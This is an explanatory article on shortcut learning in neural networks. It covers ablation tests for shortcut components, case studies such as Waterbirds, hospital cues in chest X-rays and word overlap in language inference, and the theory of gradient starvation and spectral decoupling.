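# Shortcut learning in neural networks: whether high-gradient components implement shortcuts

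## What a shortcut is, and what it means for a component to implement one

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a neural network learns a feature that only correlates with the right answer in its training data, and then gives wrong answers when that correlation no longer holds. A network that recognises cows by the grass beneath them does well on most photographs of cows but badly on photographs of cows on a beach. The problem occurs in image recognition, medical diagnosis and language models. It is easy to miss because networks are usually tested on new examples from the same source as the training data, where the correlation still holds.

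Interpretability researchers would like to know whether particular parts of a network carry a shortcut and could be removed without much harm to the rest. One suggested marker is the gradient, which measures how much a small change to a part would change the network's error. On this view, some parts receive large gradients because they help fit the training data, and they raise accuracy on similar data without improving generalisation beyond it. Ye (2026) suggested this in *The Gradient-Causal Gap* for some high-gradient parts of small networks trained to sort numbers, but interpreted the same parts differently in the paper's May 2026 revision. The hypothesis would be very useful if it held up, since gradients take little computation. Its meaning depends on how "shortcut" and "gradient" are defined and on what would show that a part implements a shortcut.

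### Shortcuts and overfitting

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut, which is a decision rule (any mapping from inputs to answers) that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Most possible decision rules are useless, and only some get the training data right. Of those, the ones that fail on new examples from the same source are overfitting. The rest are either shortcuts or the intended solution, and only the intended solution still works when the data change.

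Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would work on these images. The network could classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing it on new images with the same layout can't show which rule it learned. When Geirhos and colleagues tested it on images where location no longer predicted category, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned to use location. Images with random object sizes would have exposed a pixel-counting rule in the same way.

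In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the training source, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples drawn differently. Overfitting produces a gap between training and ID accuracy, whereas a shortcut produces a gap between ID and OOD accuracy. More examples usually reduce overfitting, because an overfitted network has learned accidental patterns in its particular training examples. More data from the same source doesn't remove a shortcut, because the shortcut relies on a pattern that holds across the whole source.

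Papers on the insides of networks often conflate shortcuts with overfitting. Ye calls high-gradient components "overfitting circuits" if removing them lowers ID accuracy, and elsewhere in the same paper calls them shortcuts. But a component that helps accuracy on new ID examples is not overfitting in the sense above. *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) instead calls memorisation a shortcut. Its "shortcut neurons" are tied to benchmark answers that a language model saw in training. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) uses the word for a failure on ID data, where a trick absorbs the training signal and the network never learns the task. A finding about one of these problems doesn't carry over to the others.

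A shortcut involves a core feature, which determines the label and keeps predicting it when conditions change, and a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data without determining it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines the difference using probability. Given the core feature, the spurious feature carries extra information about the label during training but not after deployment. This definition is precise but a little narrow. In the star-and-moon images, shape completely determines the label, so location adds no information even in training and would not count as spurious, although the network relied on it. The broader definition above is therefore better for questions about components.

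A spurious feature can inflate in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Suppose half of a set of photographs show waterbirds and half show landbirds, and the background (water or land) matches the bird in 95% of them, which is roughly the design of the Waterbirds benchmark. A rule that uses only the background scores 95% on new photographs from the same source. The same rule scores 50% if backgrounds are paired with birds at random, and 5% if the background and bird mismatch in 95% of the test images.

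Photographs in which the background gives the right answer are shortcut-consistent, and the others are shortcut-conflicting. If a share *m* of a test is consistent, then

accuracy = *m* × (accuracy on consistent examples) + (1 − *m*) × (accuracy on conflicting examples).

When *m* is 0.95, conflicting examples have little influence on training, and the training loss does not count reliance on the background as an error. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for regression models in which learning a spurious correlation can improve in-distribution performance.

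### The parts of a network and how to remove them

A neuron is the smallest working part of a neural network. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. Networks for images usually slide each small set of weights across the picture, and the resulting map of activations is called a channel.

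Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In every layer, attention heads and an MLP layer add to this stream. An attention head moves information between tokens by computing, for each token, a weighted average of information from the others, with larger weights for tokens that match what the head responds to. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each token separately. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) expresses the stream after a layer as the stream before it, plus the sum of the heads' outputs, plus the MLP's output. Each head contributes one term to this sum, so a head is a natural part to remove. "Component" can mean any of these parts, from a neuron up to an MLP layer.

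Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For classification, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it is close to zero when that probability is close to one. The gradient contains one derivative per weight, which measures how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

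Ablating a component means cancelling its contribution in a trained network and seeing what changes. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did this by multiplying a head's output by zero. In the encoder of a translation model, only 8 of 96 heads made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed alone, and in four of those cases the translations improved. The other 88 heads may still matter, because several heads can do the same work, and removing one then changes little unless the others are removed too. When Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, starting with those they estimated to be least important, the same model could lose about 20% of all its heads before its performance dropped sharply. This redundancy complicates nearly every ablation result.

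Besides zero, the replacement value can be the component's average output (mean ablation) or its output on another randomly chosen input (resample ablation). Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that ablation deletes the information the component carried, but may also do damage by feeding the rest of the network a misleading or unfamiliar value. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant that harms the network least. On a sentence-completion task in the language model GPT-2-small, the harm that remained for the median component was only 11% of that measured with zero ablation and 33% of that measured with mean ablation. Most of the measured importance therefore came from the replacement value, so two studies can disagree about the same head just because they ablate it differently.

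Patching is a gentler intervention. It replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, for example an image of the same bird against a different background. If the model's answer changes, the component was carrying information that differs between the two inputs.

### Three quantities called "the gradient of a component"

Ye differentiates the loss with respect to a component's weights and takes the overall size of the result. A large gradient means that a small change to those weights would change the loss a lot. Ye averages this size over 50 batches of OOD data, although the claim is about components that help fit the training data.

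*Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses the gradient of the correct class's score, rather than of the loss, with respect to activations. This gradient is large where slightly increasing an activation would sharply increase that score. During training, the method sets the activations with the largest gradients to zero, regardless of how large the activations themselves are.

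Gradient times activation estimates the effect of an ablation without running it. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) derived it in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. Let *h* be the activation of a unit and *L* the loss. Ablating the unit moves its activation from *h* to 0, a change of −*h*. If the loss were linear in *h*, it would change by −*h* × ∂*L*/∂*h*, and the absolute value of that product is the estimate. They use the absolute value because, after enough training, the signed product averages to about zero across examples. Michel and colleagues arrive at the same product for attention heads.

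A network with a single neuron shows how far these numbers can differ. Suppose the input is 1 and the weight is 2, so the activation is 2, and the score for the correct class is twice the activation, or 4. The standard logistic loss, log(1 + e^−score), is then about 0.018.

| Quantity | Size in this example |
|---|---|
| Weight gradient | 0.036 |
| Score gradient | 2 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.072 |
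| Actual rise in loss when the neuron is set to zero | 0.675 |

This neuron alone determines the network's answer, yet its weight gradient is tiny because the loss is almost flat once the network is confidently right. Of the three quantities, only gradient times activation is meant to estimate the ablation effect, and its estimate is about nine times too small. Li and Janson point out that gradients are local measures and can misrepresent a component's overall importance in a strongly nonlinear network. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) examines the same error in patching, where a common approximation multiplies the gradient by the change in activation. The claim that "high-gradient components are shortcuts" could therefore be true for one of these quantities and false for another.

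### A test with two kinds of example

Whichever gradient picks out a component, something else has to establish what the component does. The obvious test is to ablate it and see whether ID accuracy falls. Ye takes a fall of 39 points in one sorting network as the mark of an overfitting circuit. The same fall would follow from removing a part that sorting of any length depends on. (Ye had picked the components because they mattered less to OOD accuracy than their gradients suggested, which is some evidence, but mattering less is compatible with mattering.)

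Invented figures for the bird photographs illustrate the difficulty. Removing either component in the table lowers the network's ID accuracy by 8 points.

| | Consistent | Conflicting | ID accuracy (95% consistent) | Accuracy with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 100% | 40% | 97% | 70% |
| Without component A | 90% | 70% | 89% | 80% |
| Without component B | 92% | 32% | 89% | 62% |

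Component A was passing on information about the background, and the network generalises better without it. Component B was useful for every photograph. ID accuracy cannot distinguish the two because it is almost entirely accuracy on consistent examples, where the shortcut and the core rule give the same answer. It can also hide a component's importance on conflicting examples. If removing a component reduced conflicting accuracy from 40% to zero without affecting consistent examples, ID accuracy would fall by only 2 points, and the component would appear to do almost nothing.

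*The Heuristic Core* (2024) describes nine attention heads that appear to compute shallow features, such as word overlap, in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing any one of these heads hardly changes in-distribution accuracy, but removing some of them worsens out-of-distribution generalisation.

The better test is to ablate the component and record accuracy on consistent and conflicting examples separately.

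| Consistent examples | Conflicting examples | What the component does |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls | Holds or rises | Implements the shortcut: a shortcut component |
| Accuracy falls | Falls | Serves both the shortcut and the core rule |
| Accuracy holds | Falls | Serves the core rule, or stores exceptions |
| Accuracy holds | Holds | Nothing here, or work that other components also do |

A network that relies on the background can still reach high training accuracy by storing exceptions, which means memorising the few training photographs where the background misleads. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a small set of neurons that do this. Removing them substantially lowers accuracy on the conflicting minority and hardly affects the majority. The search for these neurons used gradients as well as weight magnitudes, so in this case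 a gradient led to something close to the opposite of a shortcut component. Testing on new conflicting examples separates the two readings in the third row, because a core rule helps with those examples and a memorised exception does not.

The pattern in the first row can also appear when an ablation damages the network so badly that it guesses. Consistent accuracy then drops from 100% to 50%, and conflicting accuracy, if it started at 20%, rises to 50%, as it might if the ablation had removed a shortcut. A control group of examples without the spurious feature helps distinguish the two cases, because accuracy on that group should stay about the same if the ablation removed only a shortcut.

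Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after planting actors' names in a few of the training reviews so that one name appeared in positive reviews and another in negative ones. In one set of runs, the model correctly classified 84% of positive reviews with the original names, 97% with the "good" actor's name and 54% with the "bad" actor's. When they switched off the attention heads that respond to the planted names, accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points on reviews where the planted name matched the sentiment, rose by 18 to 30 points where it conflicted, and barely changed with the original names. This is strong evidence that those heads implemented the shortcut.

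Not every shortcut is this easy to detect. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a model that chooses between options, each with a short name and a one-sentence description that states the actual rule. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of the model picked the option with the right name and the wrong description in 67% of the questions. Blocking the route from each option's name to its score, in four middle layers, cut this to 16%. With the original names, the same blocking left accuracy at 90%, probably because the description is enough to get the answer right when it agrees with the name, so the model didn't need the shortcut.

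Under a strict reading of the table, this route would not count as a shortcut component, which seems wrong. A large improvement on conflicting examples ought to count for a good deal even when accuracy on consistent examples holds steady. It also helps to record the margin, or how far the model's score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, because the margin can shrink while every answer stays right. There is redundancy here too. The largest effect Khan and colleagues found for any single head was about 9 percentage points, so removing one head at a time would have revealed only a small part of a shortcut that decided two thirds of the conflicting questions.

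## Shortcuts found in image, medical and language models

Comparing accuracy on shortcut-consistent and shortcut-conflicting examples can show that a network uses a spurious feature, and sometimes how heavily it relies on that feature. It doesn't show which component is responsible, and none of the well-known cases in image, medical and language models establishes this.

### Birds on the wrong background

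Waterbirds is a standard image benchmark for spurious correlations. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. Water backgrounds are oceans or lakes, and land backgrounds are forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. In the test set only half do, so there are enough mismatched images to measure accuracy on them.

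Two types of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The group sizes in the table come from *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (2022). The accuracies are for two networks that share a widely used design, ResNet-50. Both had ordinary training, which minimises the average loss and makes no correction for backgrounds. One network is from *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023), and the other is from *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*.

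| Group | Training images | Test accuracy, Le and colleagues | Test accuracy, *Uncovering Memorization Effect* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 86.5% | 35.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.9% | 57.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.5% | 96.3% |

Both networks do well when the background matches the bird and worse when it doesn't, but the hardest group differs between them. An in-distribution (ID) test would hide most of these differences. Weighting the accuracies by training group size gives about 98% for one network and 94% for the other, a gap of 4 points, although the two differ by 51 points on landbirds over water.

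Sagawa and colleagues' own results vary just as much. With standard settings, their network scored 97.3% on average (again weighted to the training proportions) and 60.0% in its worst group. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, the average was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. The fully trained network had classified every training image correctly, even in the rarest group, so its training accuracy didn't reveal the weakness either.

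A network that misclassifies waterbirds over land may still be able to recognise a waterbird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. In a network trained without any mismatched images, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had evidently learned what the birds look like, but the background was overriding those features in their predictions. This is encouraging for efforts to remove shortcuts, since removal only helps if the network has learned other useful features.

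The networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and may have learned something about birds there. But Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar result without such pretraining. They stacked a simple image (a handwritten 0 or 1) on top of a harder one, and made the simple image match the label perfectly in training. When the two halves disagreed, the networks scored 0% in the worst group. A simple classifier trained on the networks' internal features could still recover the label from the harder half, though less well when that half showed cars and trucks than when it showed digits or clothing.

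### Texture and shape

The spurious feature in Waterbirds is known because Sagawa and colleagues put it there. It is harder to tell what a network relies on in ordinary photographs. In an influential experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. People mostly went by shape, while convolutional networks (which slide small sets of weights across a picture) mostly went by texture. Many researchers concluded that these networks have a built-in bias towards texture.

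Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this. They point out that the textures in those images also carried colour and bits of local shape, and covered the background as well as the object, which made the texture signal stronger than the shape signal. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. A more basic problem is that the cue a network follows when two conflict isn't necessarily the one it depends on in normal images.

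Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed images to reduce texture, shuffled large patches to break up an object's overall shape, and shuffled small patches to break up local shape. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after smoothing and 83% after the large-patch shuffle, but only 28% after the small-patch shuffle. People kept 76% after the small-patch shuffle. A network that relied mainly on texture should have kept most of its accuracy after shuffling, because the texture inside each patch survives.

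This is good evidence against a simple texture bias, but the comparison is not quite even. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The network might have lost more than 20% of its accuracy if the smoothing had been equally severe. They also picked most of the test images because a ResNet-50 classified them confidently.

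Suppressing a feature shows how much a network relies on it, but not whether the feature is spurious, so neither experiment shows that texture is a shortcut. An elephant's skin texture is a real property of elephants, and relying on it becomes a problem only when the network has to classify images of elephants without that texture, such as drawings.

### Hospital marks in X-rays

The best-known medical case is a set of networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained one on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only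 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The network scored 0.931 when the test mixed patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH, largely because it recognised the hospital. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai data and 1.2% in the NIH data, so a rule that ignores the image and ranks patients by hospital alone scores 0.861 on the mixed test. When tested on each hospital separately, the network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients, about the same as networks trained only at that hospital (0.802 and 0.750).

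Zech and colleagues then varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia. They drew five training sets of the same size, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
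| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on patients from the training hospitals and patients from Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the network's score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which could partly reflect other differences between the patients.

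A separate network could identify the hospital from the X-ray in more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but covering it would not have removed the shortcut. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. A feature spread so widely over the image may also be spread over many of the network's components, though they didn't test that.

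Data from a single hospital can also contain shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours.

In an even more extreme case, several published COVID-19 systems had learned from datasets in which every positive X-ray came from one source and every negative X-ray from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and found that the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Performance also dropped sharply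 with a second pair of sources, both from the Valencia region of Spain. Using simpler networks or a stricter definition of a positive case did not help, so spurious features are the most likely explanation.

DeGrave and colleagues also edited the X-rays. In one pair, they swapped the markers for left and right between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

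Testing at a new hospital doesn't catch every shortcut, however. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is related to COVID-19 status in both places, a network can use it and still pass the external test. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy exposes a shortcut only if the correlation it relies on changes in the new data.

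The way a dataset is assembled affects which shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that check whether a property such as image sharpness or contrast separates positive cases from negative ones. The networks detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

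A network also won't necessarily depend on a spurious correlation in its training data. Le and colleagues trained networks to recognise skin cancer from photographs in which coloured patches appeared on nearly half of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones. A network that treated a patch as proof of a benign lesion should fail on malignant lesions with patches. But when Le and colleagues added patches to malignant images, accuracy was 65.0%, compared with 64.4% on malignant images without them. The patches may still have had some influence, since accuracy on benign images was 100% with them and 94.3% without. Le and colleagues also mapped where in the images single neurons respond, and found some that respond at the patch, some at the lesion and some at both. These maps can suggest which neurons to investigate, but they don't show how much a neuron affects the network's answer.

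More recently, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) described a different kind of shortcut in networks trained on microscope images of bowel tissue and on images of textiles, terrain and other subjects in which fine texture matters more than outline. The networks relied mostly on a few of the lowest spatial frequencies, which carry broad shading, while high frequencies carry fine detail. Removing these low frequencies from both training and test images improved in-distribution accuracy by up to 10% across the tasks. Artificial fog, which mainly disturbs low frequencies, cut the original networks' accuracy by as much as 70%, and removing the low frequencies improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%.

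Şirin and colleagues define "shortcut" more broadly than usual, to include features that make a network worse even on in-distribution data. The fog results fit the usual definition better. The in-distribution results show that a network can rely on an easy feature even when a harder one would predict the label better on the same data.

### Word overlap in language models

The classic language example comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks were predicting implication whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" doesn't, although it contains the same words. A network that checks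 only for overlap predicts implication in both cases.

The training data favored the overlap rule. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, 2,158 pairs supported the rule and 261 contradicted it. About half of the contradicting pairs had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a network could handle them by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 generated sentence pairs covering the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs. They tested four networks that had scored well on MNLI's own test set, including BERT, a leading language model of the time. On HANS, the networks were almost always right when the rule worked, but when it failed their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%.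 BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, and 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor".

BERT could probably have done better on HANS. It did well on other tests that require telling a sentence's subject from its object, so McCoy and colleagues attributed its errors mostly to the training data. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training set reduced the errors. This resembles the result with grey backgrounds, where the network had information it wasn't using.

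Single words can be shortcuts too. Sagawa and colleagues grouped MNLI sentence pairs by whether the hypothesis contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", which are much more common when the two sentences contradict each other. BERT scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% in its worst group.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, and BERT's low score on HANS in 2019 does not show how a current large language model would do on it. Shortcuts still appear in newer work on language models, such as Khan and colleagues' 2026 experiment with misleading option names. Their model had been fine-tuned on one kind of question, so the result is weak evidence about general-purpose models.

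### Scale and broad pretraining

Better training has reduced some of these problems. Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy after the fine shuffle, compared with 28% for one with basic training. Both networks were the same size, so size can't explain the improvement. A newer design, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65%. Networks trained on both images and text came closest to human behaviour overall. But several other designs, including EfficientNet and MobileNet, still depended heavily on local shape.

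The Waterbirds networks of Sagawa, Kirichenko and Le and the main X-ray networks of Zech and DeGrave all learned shortcuts despite starting from ImageNet pretraining. Foundation models are a fairer test of whether pretraining prevents shortcuts, because they train on far broader data before anyone adapts them to a task. Şirin and colleagues tested five, with 86 million to 840 million parameters (adjustable numbers), including two made specifically for tissue images. They added a final layer to each and trained only that layer. These models can also rely on low-frequency shortcuts. Large models can reduce the problem, but some were significantly less accurate than small networks trained from scratch on images without the low frequencies.

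More data also has a mixed record. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large and varied datasets contain systematic biases. However, Zech and colleagues' network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, while the networks trained on a single hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756. These differences are uncertain because the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases. Still, adding a second hospital may have improved the network's performance elsewhere even as it introduced a new shortcut.

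Overall, the evidence that better training methods help is stronger than the evidence that size does, and neither removes shortcuts reliably.

### What the cases have in common

In each of the clear cases, the spurious feature was easier to extract than the core feature. Networks identified the hospital almost perfectly, while their AUC for pneumonia within a single hospital was around 0.75 to 0.8. Checking whether two sentences share words requires no grammar, and a forest fills more of a picture than a bird does. The spurious feature was also highly predictive in training. Backgrounds matched 95% of the birds, and the overlap rule was right for 89% of the MNLI pairs to which it applied. An in-distribution test has the same correlations, so models that use the shortcut score well on it.

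Some of these cases are more useful than others for finding the components responsible. The ablation test requires labelled examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and Waterbirds and HANS include them. X-rays from a new hospital allow a less clean comparison, because the patients and equipment change along with the spurious feature. The COVID-19 data with one source for each label had no such examples, so a network that learned only to recognise the source would have made no errors for training to correct.

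## Why gradient descent learns shortcuts first

Networks trained on Waterbirds depended on backgrounds, and networks trained on MNLI depended on word overlap, although the birds and the grammar of the sentences were more reliable guides to the label. This happened largely because the weights are small in the first few steps of training, and the features that reduce the loss fastest then also grow fastest.

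### One step by hand

A logistic regression with two inputs, a core feature and a spurious feature, is small enough to work out on paper. Each label *y* is +1 or −1. The core feature equals *y*, and the spurious feature equals 4*y* in 90% of examples and −4*y* in the other 10%. The model's score is a weighted sum of the two features. The margin is *y* times the score, and the loss is log(1 + e^−margin).

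One step of gradient descent adds this amount to each weight:

learning rate × average of (*p* × *y* × feature), where *p* = 1/(1 + e^margin).

Here *p*, the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, acts as an error signal. With both weights at zero, the model gives both labels equal probability, so *p* is 0.5 for every example. The learning rate is 1.

| | Core feature | Spurious feature |
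|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 | 4 |
| Share of examples where it is right, minus share where it is wrong | 1 | 0.8 |
| First update to its weight | 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Size of its contribution to the score after the update | 0.5 | 6.4 |

The spurious feature now contributes almost 13 times as much to the score as the core feature. A feature's size affects its contribution twice, because a larger feature produces a larger gradient and the new weight then multiplies that feature's larger value. After this one step, the margin is 6.9 on shortcut-consistent examples and −5.9 on shortcut-conflicting ones, so the model misclassifies every conflicting example with high confidence.

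The spurious weight has the larger gradient because its feature is large and usually predicts the label correctly, not because the feature is spurious. If the feature sizes were swapped, the first updates would be 2.0 for the core weight and 0.4 for the spurious weight. This counts against the idea that a large gradient marks a shortcut, at least early in training.

The shortcut's early lead need not last. The core feature alone can classify every example correctly, and with only these two features and small enough steps, gradient descent would eventually produce a model that relies on it almost entirely. If a network still uses the shortcut at the end of training, that needs a further explanation. Learning the shortcut might slow the learning of the core feature, or the network might fit the conflicting examples some other way.

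### Gradient starvation

All the features in an example share one error signal, *p*, which is 0.5 at a margin of zero and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once a feature has produced a large margin, every other feature in that example receives very little gradient, however informative it is.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They analysed two features that appear in only one of two classes, so neither feature is spurious. One appears in every example of the class and the other in a fraction *r* of them. If a hidden neuron responds to the common feature with strength *a* and to the rare one with strength *b*, and its output weight is *z*, then *b* grows at the rate

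*r* × *z* / (1 + e^(*z*(*a* + *b*))).

As the response to the common feature grows, the network learns the rare one more slowly, because *a* is in the denominator. If the rare feature appears in 10% of the class, the network is at most 72% confident about an example with only the rare feature by the time it is 99.99% confident about examples with only the common one. If the rare feature appears in 1%, the limit is 52%, barely better than guessing. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that the two classes activate different neurons from the start.

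Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats, and trained a network to tell them apart. It scored 100% on test images with the same changes and 43.2% on the original test images. They concluded that brightness had starved all the other features. The test accuracy doesn't quite establish this, because a network can learn one feature and still base its predictions on another, as Kirichenko and colleagues found with their stacked images.

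In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) gave a more general account. They studied very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where the output is nearly a linear function of the weights throughout training. They defined a "feature" as a direction in the space of weights, not a visible property such as brightness. They obtained the features by calculating how each training example's output depends on every weight and splitting the result into independent directions. Each feature has a strength *s*, and the trained network has a response *z* to it.

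Feature 1 starves feature 2 if d*z*₂/d(*s*₁²) is negative, meaning that strengthening feature 1 would weaken the trained network's response to feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens in a two-class task with cross-entropy (the logistic loss used above) when two features have unequal strengths and overlap slightly across the examples. The choice of loss matters because, under squared error, a linearised network learns each direction independently.

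In a small experiment, a network with 500 hidden neurons was trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the points were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network ignored the vertical position almost completely. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a different optimiser didn't change this.

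Starvation can also be useful. If the strong feature is the core one, starvation helps to keep the network from fitting weak, accidental patterns.

### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues derived a remedy from their equations, called spectral decoupling. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's scores, so the loss for each example becomes

log(1 + e^−margin) + (*c*/2) × score².

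With *c* = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.6. Once an example passes that margin, strengthening an already strong feature no longer reduces the loss. In the linearised theory, the penalty removes the coupling between features entirely.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on coloured handwritten digits. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, so a network that used only shape could score at most 75%. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the batch, and in 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 23.7% and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. However, they used the test condition to choose the training settings, so the result shows that spectral decoupling can change which features a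 network uses, but is weaker evidence of how well it would do in practice.

Spectral decoupling did not remove the shortcut. On blank images with only the misleading colour, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. The ordinary network was completely confident in the colour, while the network trained with spectral decoupling was less confident and also used the digit's shape when a digit was present. A network can therefore generalise better with its shortcut intact, and a search for shortcut components might find them in both networks.

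The method also seemed to work well on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious feature. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 40.4% to 83.2%. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later found a smaller gain in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. When they tuned the learning rate and weight decay of ordinary training too, they got 72.8% without spectral decoupling and 81.4% with it.

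### Why cross-entropy can keep the shortcut

One common explanation of shortcut learning is that the shortcut carries extra information about the label during training. Puli and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain cases like Waterbirds, where the bird completely determines the label, so a network could reach zero loss without using the background.

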